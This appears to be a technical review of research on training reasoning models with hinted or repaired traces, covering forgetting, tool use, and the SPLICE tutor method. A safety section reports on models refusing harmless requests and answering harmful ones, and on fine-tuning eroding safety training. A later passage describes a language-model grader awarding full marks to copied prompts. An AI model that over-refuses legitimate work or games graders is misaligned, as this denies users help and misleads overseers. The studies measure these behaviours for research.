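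| Training | Llama 1B, IFEval | Llama 1B, MMLU | Llama 1B, Countdown | Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | Qwen 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on own correct answers, sampled once | 6.9 (52) | 34.6 (39) | 25.3 (797) | 3.0 (25) | 14.0 (3.0) | 19.5 (896) |
| SFT on a 70B model's answers | 26.2 (61) | 28.9 (48) | 24.2 (1,255) | 6.2 (48) | 11.9 (9.2) | 29.5 (847) |
| GRPO | 1.6 (2.6) | 0.3 (4.1) | −0.6 (71) | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (35) |

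In three of the six cases, a model lost more from training on its own answers than from training on another model's. When the researchers had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and the models learned the new task at least comparably well. A developer who uses RFT could do the same without running RL, but would need to sample more.

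Part of the damage in the table may come from the learning rate of 0.0001, the same high rate the DART team used to re-run START. A tenth of that rate reduced forgetting, but the models didn't learn the new task as well, even with more training. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, trained at 0.000005, still forgot a lot. SFT on Countdown raised the larger Llama's score on that task by 25.5 points but lowered its score elsewhere by 36.4, while GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere.

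The table also shows that $D$ is an imperfect warning of forgetting. Llama lost nothing at a $D$ of 71, while Qwen lost 14 points at a $D$ of 3. The correlation between $D$ and forgetting across runs was only 0.52, so no fixed value of $D$ can count as safe. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with RL also began to forget when the target was far from anything it already did.

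### What carries over to hinted traces

Training on hinted traces probably wouldn't cause losses of the same size. A small instruct model that learns mathematics from DeepSeek-R1 has to replace its short answers with very long ones, whereas a reasoning model trained on hinted traces can keep its style because it wrote nearly all of the text itself. None of the models in the two studies was already a long-form reasoning model, and the researchers looked for damage to unrelated subjects, not to mathematics without a calculator.

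But having written most of a trace itself gives a model only weak protection, since training on answers written entirely by the model could do as much damage as training on another model's answers. START and CoRT both fine-tuned for several passes on fixed datasets. DART is closer to the favourable case because it samples new attempts throughout training, but its software still inserts the hints.

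The formula for $D$ suggests that a developer should include some traces in which the model reaches the answer without the hint, which START's strict filter excluded. $D$ increases much more when training nearly removes the model's old option than when it only adds a new one. Suppose the original model would begin a hint at a certain point with probability 0.001. If the trained model does so half the time, that point contributes about 0.69 to $D$. If it does so 99.9% of the time, the point contributes about 6.9.

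### Testing a model with and without its tool

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on such a mixture and then tested them without tools. The data contained no inserted hints, but these tests are the most direct evidence available on whether a reasoning model keeps its native ability while learning to use tools.

Merely offering a model a tool can lower its accuracy. The untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did worse on BeyondAIME with Python enabled, and its pass@4 also fell, from 79% to 68%. It hardly ever called Python, so the changed prompt or setting must have caused the drop. If a developer compares a trained model only with the original model in the tool-enabled setting, part of the apparent gain is recovery from this drop.

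The results for the 4-billion-parameter model after SFT illustrate this. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows how many attempts ran out of tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | HMMT 2025, tool | BeyondAIME, tool | BeyondAIME, no tool | Cut off, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 | 0 |
| Tool-using traces only | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 | 44 |
| Mixed with text-only traces | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 19 |
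| Mixed, traces up to 16,000 tokens | 82.5 | 53.3 | not reported | not reported |

On BeyondAIME, every fine-tuned model using Python scored slightly below the original model without Python. Scores on HMMT did improve, but by less than they appear to, because the original model scored 68.8% without a tool.

Mixing in text-only traces recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy the model had lost without tools, with almost no loss when the tool was available. Nearly a fifth of the attempts without a tool still hit the limit after training on the mixture. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers should control the share of tool-use examples. Their evidence supports including some text-only traces, but they compare only one mixture with training that included none, so the best share is unknown.

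The smaller model also had to be able to learn from the traces. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, the two candidate teachers, both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools, but they used Python differently. GPT-OSS wrote short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that built on variables from earlier ones. MiniMax wrote longer, self-contained programs, averaging 325 tokens, and used no code on a third of the problems. After each student trained on 16,000 traces from one teacher, the GPT-OSS student was more accurate than the MiniMax student and made 29.3 tool calls per attempt, compared with 1.2. It also used fewer tokens, 37,200 compared with 68,300.

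The suggested reason is that a small model can write short snippets more reliably and use each result immediately. That's plausible, but the two sets of traces also differed in how often they used code. The choice of problems mattered too. HMMT accuracy was 75.0% with traces from problems where the teacher did much better with Python than without, and 69.6% with traces from randomly chosen problems. START similarly kept problems that the model failed without a hint and solved with one, but this selection method is more careful because it compares average success over several attempts.

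It was harder to judge how long to fine-tune, because a higher score after SFT didn't always mean a better starting point for RL. With the 30-billion-parameter model, RL collapsed if it began after one pass through the data, when the tool calls were still mostly pointless, but it worked after eight passes. After sixteen, single-attempt accuracy was higher than after eight, but RL collapsed again, apparently because the model had begun to copy quirks of the teacher.

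For the RL stage, the team collected 4,325 hard problems and gave the model each one both with and without a tool. The reward depended only on the result, with no bonus for calling Python. Training collapsed when the model was updated four times on each batch of attempts, but stayed stable with a single update on fresh attempts. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts per problem.

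| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMOAnswerBench | APEX 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B original, no tool | 82.5 | 68.8 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 2.8 | 53.1 |
| 4B trained, no tool | 79.2 | 71.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 5.6 | 55.1 |
| 4B trained, tool | 96.7 | 86.7 | 71.3 | 68.9 | 13.9 | 67.5 |
| 30B original, no tool | 88.8 | 75.6 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| 30B trained, no tool | 89.2 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 62.8 |
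| 30B trained, tool | 99.2 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 16.7 | 74.2 |

(The means here are plain averages of the five scores. The published averages are higher, probably because they give larger tests more weight.)

When tested without tools, the trained models did worse in only one of ten comparisons, with a loss equivalent to one of the 30 problems on AIME 2025. This is good evidence that a reasoning model can learn to use Python and still solve problems without it.

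The result doesn't rule out a loss from learning to use tools, because the model also practised hard problems in plain text during RL, and that practice may have raised its scores enough to hide one. A version trained by RL on the text problems alone would give a fairer comparison. The result is also weak evidence about DART, which had no separate text-only problems in its training.

### Does safety depend on the thinking?

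Safety researchers also insert text into reasoning traces, to make a model consider whether a request is harmful. This assumes that what the model writes while thinking affects its decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested this assumption in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), using four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, 2,500 harmful requests and at least 2,885 harmless ones.

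A linear classifier trained only on the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every refused request scores higher than every answered one. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal state and not in the text.

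This alone isn't a fault, because the model has processed the whole request by the first thinking token, and many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. But later thinking also had little influence. When the researchers cut traces after 20% of their length and sampled eight responses from each, the responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Switching thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the outcome did change, thinking reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

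Between 15% and 34% of traces looked like deliberation, with sentences leaning towards refusal and later ones towards helping. Ri and colleagues cut these traces before and after the change of direction and sampled 100 responses from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. A test of this size can miss a moderate shift, such as from 50% to 60%, but about three-quarters of the changes came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

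### Nine safety methods

Ri and colleagues then tested three methods that insert text during use and six that train the model. SafePath puts a short safety statement at the start of the trace, PSR adds regular prompts to reflect, and SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model's uncertainty suggests it is about to settle on a decision. Among the training methods, STAR-1 and SafeKey fine-tune on safety reasoning from other models, R1-ACT adds a harm-assessment step to the training traces, and ThinkSafe uses reasoning the model itself writes when steered towards refusal. RAPO and STAIR also train on comparisons between better and worse reasoning. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

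| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
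| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No method reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals on any model, including the fourth in the study, Olmo-3-7B-Think. The tradeoff was clearly bad on Phi-4-Reasoning, where the inserted reminders reduced harmful answers by about 15 points but increased needless refusals by about 32. The requests were deliberately difficult, which may explain why needless refusals increased so much more than in the Thinking Intervention tests.

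Most of the methods made models refuse more, but STAR-1 and SafeKey made GPT-OSS-20B much more willing to answer harmful requests. OpenAI had already given that model safety training, and fine-tuning on other models' traces may have overwritten that training.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the training methods don't improve the trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. That standard is strict, and many developers would accept RAPO's results on Qwen3-8B, where it reduced harmful answers by 52 points but increased refusals of harmless requests by 29. The model may have become better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, or it may just refuse more readily after almost never refusing before.

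The inserted reminders also reduced changes of direction in the traces in 22 of 24 measurements. Changes that affected the outcome were already rare, at one in every 5 to 11 traces. A model that immediately recognises a harmful request doesn't need to change direction, so the drop isn't harmful in itself. But it contradicts the idea that these reminders work by making the model deliberate.

Training on the model's own traces didn't preserve its habit of changing direction while reasoning. ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use such traces, kept the early refusal signal but reduced the changes of direction, including those that mattered. STAR-1 and SafeKey weakened the early signal but largely kept the changes that mattered. Each group has two methods, and the groups differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that training on familiar text can still change how a model reasons.

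### Training on deliberately bad reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, report a method that did reduce both kinds of error. They first showed that unsafe opening reasoning easily misleads a model. When R1-Qwen-32B had to continue from the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, its share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%.

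RECAP uses such openings in RL training. It starts the trace for a harmful request with reasoning that favours helping, and the trace for a harmless request with reasoning that favours refusal. The model earns a high reward only if it changes course. The loss excludes the inserted opening, so the model isn't trained to write it. About half of the safety prompts have such an opening, and the mathematics problems in the same training run have none. The table compares RECAP with ordinary RL on the same prompts for R1-Llama-8B, in percent.

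| Test | Original | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with an unsafe opening | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Disguised harmful requests, safe answers | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| XSTest harmless requests, helpful answers | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |

The improvement on disguised requests matters because nobody inserted anything into the model's reasoning in that test. Mathematics scores also held up, but the models used here had no tools, so those scores provide no evidence about training on tool hints.

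RECAP was not among the nine methods that Ri and colleagues tested, and its evaluation used easier requests. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Peng and colleagues replaced the whole reasoning trace with an unsafe one and made the model answer immediately. The RECAP model still gave a safe answer 98% of the time. It had no chance to correct the reasoning, so it must have disregarded the trace. RECAP may therefore teach a model to judge the request independently of the trace, whether or not it also teaches the model to reflect. Peng and colleagues found more self-reflection in the RECAP model's traces, but Ri and colleagues' results show that such passages often have no effect.

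When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning at the start of the model's chain of thought for harmful requests, the trained model was less safe than after ordinary RL. They suggest that the model earned the reward by following the safe opening and never learned to recover from a bad one. Helpful openings also produce more groups in which every attempt succeeds, and the model learns nothing from those groups in GRPO-style training.

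This result suggests that masking helpful hints from the loss is risky, because the model then practises continuing from hints it hasn't learned to write. It doesn't count directly against START or DART, where the loss includes the hint and the model learns to write it. Adding an unsafe opening to every safety prompt also worked less well than adding one to only some, because the model got no practice in starting safely by itself.

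Work on supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. *AdvChain* (ICLR 2026) argues that training on flawless reasoning causes a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into harmful answers or excessive refusals because the model hasn't learned to correct itself. Retraining may not always be necessary, though. The method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* inserts a brief reminder when the thinking turns harmful, and this is needed only in the first few steps. That fits the finding that the outcome is usually settled early.

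### What each design can show about preservation

Of these designs, only the comparison with and without Python tests whether tool training reduces accuracy without the tool. The forgetting studies cover other subjects, so they could detect a loss of general knowledge but not a loss of the ability to do mathematics without code. Pass@k could be calculated from the success counts of repeated attempts without the tool. Cheng and colleagues ran eight attempts per problem but report only average accuracy for the final models, which could hide a drop in the number of problems the models can solve.

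A developer can compute the average surprise of the training text before training, but can estimate the divergence $D$ only once the model is trained. To do so, the developer samples ordinary traces from the original model and computes the probability that the trained model assigns to them. A sharp fall from the original model's probabilities would show that the model has stopped reasoning as it did before, even if every hint looked harmless before training. The same $D$ can accompany very different losses in accuracy, so an accuracy test is still necessary.

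Ri and colleagues' test is more informative about habits than counting phrases. Researchers could apply it to mathematics by cutting a trace just before and just after a self-check, sampling answers from both versions, and comparing their accuracy. Doing this on the original and trained models would show whether training had removed only redundant checks or also the ones that catch mistakes, which the CoRT results do not show.

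## A tutor model that cuts and repairs traces: SPLICE, October 2026

Most of the methods above need to know whether the final answer is right, but a proof has no final answer. A failed proof attempt also often contains pages of sound reasoning before it goes wrong. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPLICE, which keeps the useful part of a failed trace, cuts off the rest and adds a hint.

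SPLICE uses models in three roles. The demonstrator, a reasoning model called Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes the traces. The tutor, which checks the demonstrator's work and writes the hints, is Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two cheaper Gemini models for lighter tasks. It has a human-written reference solution to each problem, so it never has to solve one itself. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, learns from the finished traces by supervised fine-tuning and gets no help when tested.

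### One round of the loop

Before the demonstrator starts, the tutor divides the reference solution into an ordered list of substeps. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The demonstrator reasons and writes out a solution, in chunks of up to 16,000 tokens.
2. The tutor compares the written solution with the reference five times. If all five verdicts are positive, the trace goes into the dataset.
3. Otherwise, the tutor marks each substep as correct, incorrect or missing, and finds the last paragraph of the trace that did constructive work. Software deletes everything after it.
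4. Software sets the hint level, which starts at 0. If the solution has more correct substeps than any earlier attempt, the level falls by one. If not, it rises by one, to a maximum of 4.
5. The tutor writes a hint for the first substep that isn't yet correct, then rewrites it in the demonstrator's style.
6. Software adds the hint to the shortened trace, and the demonstrator continues from there.

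After 15 chunks, the software gives up on the problem.

In the algorithm Mahdavi and colleagues published, the tutor normally steps in only after the demonstrator has finished a solution, although they describe it as watching while the demonstrator writes. The demonstrator can therefore write thousands of tokens after an early mistake before the tutor corrects it.

Requiring five positive verdicts keeps out bad proofs but also rejects some good ones. If each verdict independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof, the proof would fail the check 41% of the time, and the demonstrator would then get an unnecessary hint.

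When cutting a trace, the tutor is instructed to keep everything up to the latest useful paragraph, and a paragraph counts as useful if it finds or fixes an earlier mistake. Some errors and their corrections will therefore remain, although Mahdavi and colleagues write that a finished trace never contains a known error followed by its correction. Keeping them may be good if the student is meant to learn to correct itself.

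### Five levels of hint

In an invented example, the problem is to prove that 30 divides $n^5-n$ for every integer $n$. The demonstrator factors the expression as $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)(n^2+1)$ and explains why 6 divides the product of three consecutive integers. It then checks divisibility by 5 for $n$ from 1 to 10 and declares the proof complete. The tutor rejects this as proof by example and cuts the trace after the paragraph about 6. The next hint depends on the level.

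| Level | What the hint gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | I still need to prove that 5 divides the product. |
| 1 | The claim to establish | I should show that 5 divides $n^2+1$ whenever it divides none of $n-1$, $n$ and $n+1$. |
| 2 | A method | In the remaining cases $n=5k\pm2$, so I can substitute that into $n^2+1$ and look for a factor of 5. |
| 3 | An outline of the argument | If $n$ leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 on division by 5, then 5 divides $n$, $n-1$ or $n+1$. If it leaves 2 or 3, I can show that 5 divides $n^2+1$. As 5 and 6 share no factor, 30 divides the product. |
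| 4 | The missing step itself | If $n=5k\pm2$, then $n^2+1=25k^2\pm20k+5=5(5k^2\pm4k+1)$, so 5 divides it. |

The demonstrator gets a level-4 hint only after stalling at least four times. The amount of help therefore depends on how the current attempt is going, whereas Hint-GRPO gives fixed fractions of a solution.

### Getting the demonstrator to use the hint

Reasoning models often argue with inserted text or stop thinking soon after it. In early runs of SPLICE, the demonstrator either closed its reasoning immediately after the insertion or began the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and went back to its own approach. The team took three measures to prevent this.

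The first is restyling, in which a Gemini model rewrites the hint using phrases from the demonstrator's traces and is told not to add any mathematics. The finished trace should read as one writer's work because the student will learn from all of it.

Each hint also begins by keeping the question open. It states that the reasoning isn't finished, proposes something to verify and asks two to five specific questions. At level 4, an instruction to check the supplied derivation replaces the questions. In the invented problem, a level-0 hint might enter the trace like this:

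> Okay, I'm not done yet, because I've only checked 5 for a few values. Let me look at $n=2$ again: the factor $n^2+1$ is 5 there. Which values of $n$ do the first three factors leave uncovered? What does $n^2+1$ look like for those values? So the next thing to prove is that 5 divides the product.

The questions reveal more than the level-0 hint in the table because they point to the right factor. The real tutor bases its questions on the errors and the next substep, so the low levels may often reveal more than their definitions suggest.

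Finally, for 200 tokens after a hint, software prevents the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using any of 11 words, including "wait", "but", "however", "actually" and "no", so it has to work with the hint before it can reject it.

This is reasonable while the tutor has a correct solution. But the student learns from traces that contain no objection to a hint for the first 200 tokens, and its own hints at test time may be wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues report that the three measures made the demonstrator use hints more often, but they give no rates and don't test the measures separately.

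### What the loop produced

The team ran SPLICE on 2,500 problems, a mix of AIME questions up to 2023 and olympiad proofs up to 2024. It produced accepted traces for 2,130 of them (778 AIME problems and 1,352 proofs). The demonstrator solved 768 without help, and the other 1,362 traces contain at least one hint. On the remaining 370 problems, the demonstrator ignored or contradicted even the strongest hints until the budget ran out.

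The share of problems with a usable trace thus rose from 31% to 85%. As with START, some of the rise may come from extra attempts. SPLICE can't rule this out because it has no control in which the demonstrator continues from the same cut without a hint.

A similar method does have one. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the same model as SPLICE's student, repair its own failed traces. The model compares its trace with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes a single step to replace it. The team tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each, with 32 new attempts per problem:

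| Where the model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| After the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| After its own correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| After a correction by a 30B model | 101 | 2.87% |

On problems this hard, a correction helps far more than another try from the same point. The results also suggest that SPLICE might work with a weaker tutor than Gemini, but Mahdavi and colleagues haven't tested this.

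SPLICE trains on the whole finished trace, while InT fine-tunes only on the text up to the end of the correction, leaving out the continuation. When Yang and colleagues included the continuation, the number of training problems the model could solve fell from 202 to 111 out of 235. They think that copying complete solutions narrows what the model will explore in the later RL stage. SPLICE has no RL stage, so its student has to learn from the traces how to finish a solution.

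### Results against unedited traces

Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned the same student on five datasets to measure how much the editing helps. One contains all 2,500 traces that the demonstrator produced without tutoring, both correct and incorrect. Another keeps only the 768 correct ones, as in rejection sampling. The other three are SPLICE datasets with different amounts of filtering.

The AIME score is the average over 90 problems from 2024 to 2026, with eight attempts each. The proof score is out of 7 and covers 45 problems from recent Canadian, Iranian and international olympiads, with 32 attempts each.

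| Training data | Traces | AIME, % | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2,500 | 60.6 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unedited, correct only | 768 | 59.9 | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, unfiltered | 2,130 | 61.5 | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, damaged traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4 | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, over-hinted traces also removed | 1,790 | 64.2 | 1.14 | 45 |

With the damaged traces removed, SPLICE beats the unedited data by 3.9 points on AIME before rounding (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and by 0.17 on proofs (0.09 to 0.27). Both gains are statistically clear, but the proof scores remain very low, with two-thirds of the SPLICE student's attempts scoring less than 1 out of 7.

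Most of the student's improvement probably came from ordinary distillation. The paper gives no score for the untrained student, but Qwen reports 47.4% for it on AIME 2025. Training on the unedited traces raised this to 60.0%, and training on the SPLICE traces raised it to 64.6%, so nearly three-quarters of the gain came without the tutor's edits. The exact share is uncertain because Qwen may have used different test settings.

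Against the correct-only dataset, the same version of SPLICE leads by 4.6 points on AIME. Its 0.11 lead on proofs could be due to chance (−0.01 to 0.23). The unfiltered version has a clearer lead on proofs, 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27), but not on AIME.

The correct-only dataset is also a weak form of rejection sampling. Mahdavi and colleagues write that it can't be enlarged because it contains every problem the demonstrator solves unaided. But they also define a failure as an attempt that stalled, "not a problem the demonstrator could never solve", so more attempts per problem would very likely have produced more correct traces. The dataset is little more than a third the size of SPLICE's, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of having more problems.

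### How far to trust the proof grades

Three language models graded the proofs, each using a rubric based on the reference solutions. Their average score correlated with human grades at 0.80 on 90 proofs, slightly better than the published protocol the team had adapted. One grader sometimes gave full marks to an attempt that contained only repeated copies of the prompt, so the team added a rule for cases where that grader's score was the highest and the three scores differed widely.

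Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the SPLICE solutions that were good enough for training. It was also a grader, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the student may have learned to write proofs that Gemini models score highly. The AIME results don't have this problem, because a program can check those answers.

A larger concern is that many attempts never finished. The student often began to repeat itself and never ended its reasoning, so there was no written proof to grade. Software then cut the trace where the repetition began, or at the last complete paragraph if there was no repetition, and made the student write up a solution. Mahdavi and colleagues call this force-closing and applied it to all five students.

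| Training data | Attempts that finished naturally | Their mean score | Of these, scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,268 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Unedited, correct only | 827 | 1.18 | 24 |
| SPLICE, unfiltered | 843 | 1.27 | 16 |
| SPLICE, damaged traces removed | 820 | 1.12 | 17 |
| SPLICE, over-hinted traces also removed | 927 | 1.16 | 28 |

The student trained on unedited traces finished 88% of its attempts, while the main SPLICE student finished 57%. Of the SPLICE student's 41 best proofs, 24 came from force-closed attempts. Without those it has 17, fewer than the 20 from the student trained on unedited traces.

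If every unfinished attempt scored zero, the mean would be about 0.87 for the unedited data and about 0.64 for SPLICE. SPLICE's advantage on proofs therefore depends on software that detects a loop and asks for a write-up. A developer could add such software to a finished product, and the good scores after force-closing suggest that the student had often found a solution before it got stuck. Without the software, though, the model would probably do worse than one trained by ordinary distillation.

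Something other than hints may also have caused the unfinished attempts. The student trained on the 768 correct traces saw no hints, yet it too finished only 57% of its attempts, partly because it often ended its reasoning with a token meant for calling tools.

### What the filters changed

SPLICE records every hint and cut, and Mahdavi and colleagues used these records to find faulty traces. They first removed 121 traces with damaged text. Gemini had rewritten most of these to shorten them after they grew beyond 50,000 tokens. In others, reasoning had leaked into the solution, or the solution answered a different problem.

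Removing the damaged traces increased the number of proofs scoring 6 or more from 25 to 41 and raised AIME accuracy by about three points. The mean proof score fell slightly because there were fewer partly correct proofs. Among proofs scoring at least 4, the share scoring 6 or more rose from 19% to 33%.

The team then removed 219 traces in which the hints had reached level 4 without any progress. This had little effect on accuracy, but 107 more attempts finished naturally, and repetition became less common among the rest. The student had probably learned to repeat itself from these traces, which show a model doing the same.

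These effects match what the team predicted from the type of fault, which makes the explanations more convincing. But the team trained only one model on each dataset, and the published intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Removing 6% of the data may affect the results less than changing the random seed.

### How unusual is a hinted trace?

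The paper measures how predictable the traces are to the demonstrator's base model. One measure is the average surprise per token, the negative log-probability described earlier. The other is the number of tokens at which the entropy is above 2 nats, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely words. The table gives medians.

| Traces | Surprise per token, nats | High-entropy tokens per thousand |
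|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| SPLICE, no hint needed | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| SPLICE, with hints | 0.38 | 9.9 |

The typical token has a probability of 78% in an unedited trace and 68% in a hinted one. Hints don't explain the whole drop, since even the SPLICE traces without hints are less predictable than the unedited ones. The hinted traces also come from problems the demonstrator had failed, and a model is probably less certain on hard problems anyway.

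Still, the hints themselves could account for most of the difference between the last two rows. They make up 3.5% to 4.6% of all training tokens, and their surprisal per token under the untrained student is about six times that of the demonstrator's text. If hints are 5% of a hinted trace, at 1.74 nats per token, and the rest stays at 0.29, the average is 0.36, close to the measured 0.38. Hints therefore account for about a fifth of the loss at the start of fine-tuning. Even after restyling, they are evidently less probable under the model than ordinary text, though nobody has measured how much less probable they would be without it.

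In InT, the most predictable training text produced the best model, and human-written solutions, which were the least predictable, did badly. SPLICE seems to show the opposite, since its hinted traces were less predictable than the unedited ones but more useful. Although the two studies measured predictability with different models, together they suggest that a developer shouldn't choose training data by average predictability alone.

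### The student starts to write its own hints

After training on SPLICE traces, the student wrote passages in the style of the tutor's hints, although nobody was inserting any. These passages appeared in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts. With the over-hinted traces removed, the rates were 23.1% and 15.0%. Students trained without hints wrote no such passages.

To see what these passages do, the team measured the student's uncertainty in different parts of its traces, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the number of high-entropy tokens per thousand.

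| Part of the trace | Untrained student | Trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Self-written hint | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Up to three paragraphs after the hint | 17.3 | 35.0 |

Training made the student more certain in ordinary text and much less certain after a hint. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret the hints as a learned signal that the student has reached a difficult decision and should explore. The ban on words like "wait" may also have lowered certainty after hints. It removed some of the demonstrator's most likely continuations just after each hint, so the student may have learned from text that was unusually varied at that point.

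The paper also argues that the student didn't simply memorise the tutor's wording. According to an appendix, the trained student's loss is 1.77 nats per token on tutor-written hints and only 0.26 on its own hints. But the main results list 0.26 for the untrained student and 0.06 for the trained one. If the 1.77 also comes from the untrained student, it doesn't show whether the student memorised the tutor's wording during training.

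It's unclear whether the self-written hints improve the proofs. Attempts with a hint score about half a point higher than attempts without one, but this is mostly because the student writes hints on problems it has some chance of solving. Among attempts at the same problem, the difference is only 0.16 points (0.01 to 0.34), and it is even smaller for the other two SPLICE students.

Mahdavi and colleagues mention training on the same traces with the hint tokens masked from the loss, but they haven't run this experiment. It would show whether the scores depend on the student learning to write hints or whether the repaired reasoning is enough.

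Hints based on a reference solution might also push the student towards that solution's approach, but this didn't happen with the filtered data. The student tried an average of 3.4 approaches per problem, the same as with unedited traces. With unfiltered data, it tried 3.1, a drop that could be due to chance.

### A student with no long reasoning to preserve

SPLICE can't show whether training on hinted traces preserves a model's native reasoning, because its student wasn't a reasoning model. According to its model card, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 doesn't produce a thinking block. The student therefore had to learn to reason at length from the traces, as AgentMath's models did. The team also tested only mathematics, so the student may have lost other abilities unnoticed.

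The results may not carry over to a reasoning model. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied a different way of using reference solutions. The student writes an attempt, and a copy of the same model that can see the solution acts as teacher. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. All five reasoning models in the study became less accurate on competition mathematics. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

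Giving the teacher the solution seems to cause the harm. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when a larger model taught Qwen3-1.7B without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher was given it, and the student then wrote "wait" about a third less often. A teacher given the answer assigns low probability to doubts and changes of direction, even in attempts where they lead to the right answer. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage, which supports SPLICE's policy of starting with small hints.

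Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that SPLICE might avoid this problem because its student is an instruct model, or because the demonstrator writes nearly all of the text without seeing the solution. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show which reason matters. The first is little reassurance to anyone training a reasoning model, and the evidence for it is slight. In Kaur and colleagues' comparison on a number puzzle, the two instruct models gained only 0.6 points each, while one reasoning model lost 1.1 and the other gained 1.6.

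Learning another model's style might also make a reasoning model worse. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming solutions by GPT-OSS-120B, and its score on OJBench, a set of contest problems, fell from 18.8% to 8.7%. They then had the two models write each solution together, with GPT-OSS writing the technical content and Qwen3-8B the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see". Training on these solutions raised the score to 25.4%, even though GPT-OSS wrote more than three-quarters of the text. Style may not be the whole explanation, because the jointly written solutions were also more often correct within the token limit.

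*Weasel* (2026), a method for training web agents, takes a similar precaution by having each model write its own reasoning for an expert's actions. The paper reports that reasoning models sometimes got worse when they learned from another model's traces.

SPLICE restyles hints to match the demonstrator, so the trace is consistent but doesn't necessarily sound like the student. For a reasoning model, it would be safer to use the same model as both demonstrator and student, because the student would then be training on text that is nearly all its own. Any test for lost ability would need a high token limit, because in Kaur and colleagues' tests the damage hardly showed at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and became clear only above 32,000.

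### From annotating traces to writing solutions

SPLICE doesn't require anyone to read or annotate traces. Processing a failed attempt typically takes eight calls to Gemini models: five verdicts, an assessment, a hint and a restyling. People did write the reference solutions, which the team took from Art of Problem Solving, a website where people discuss competition problems.

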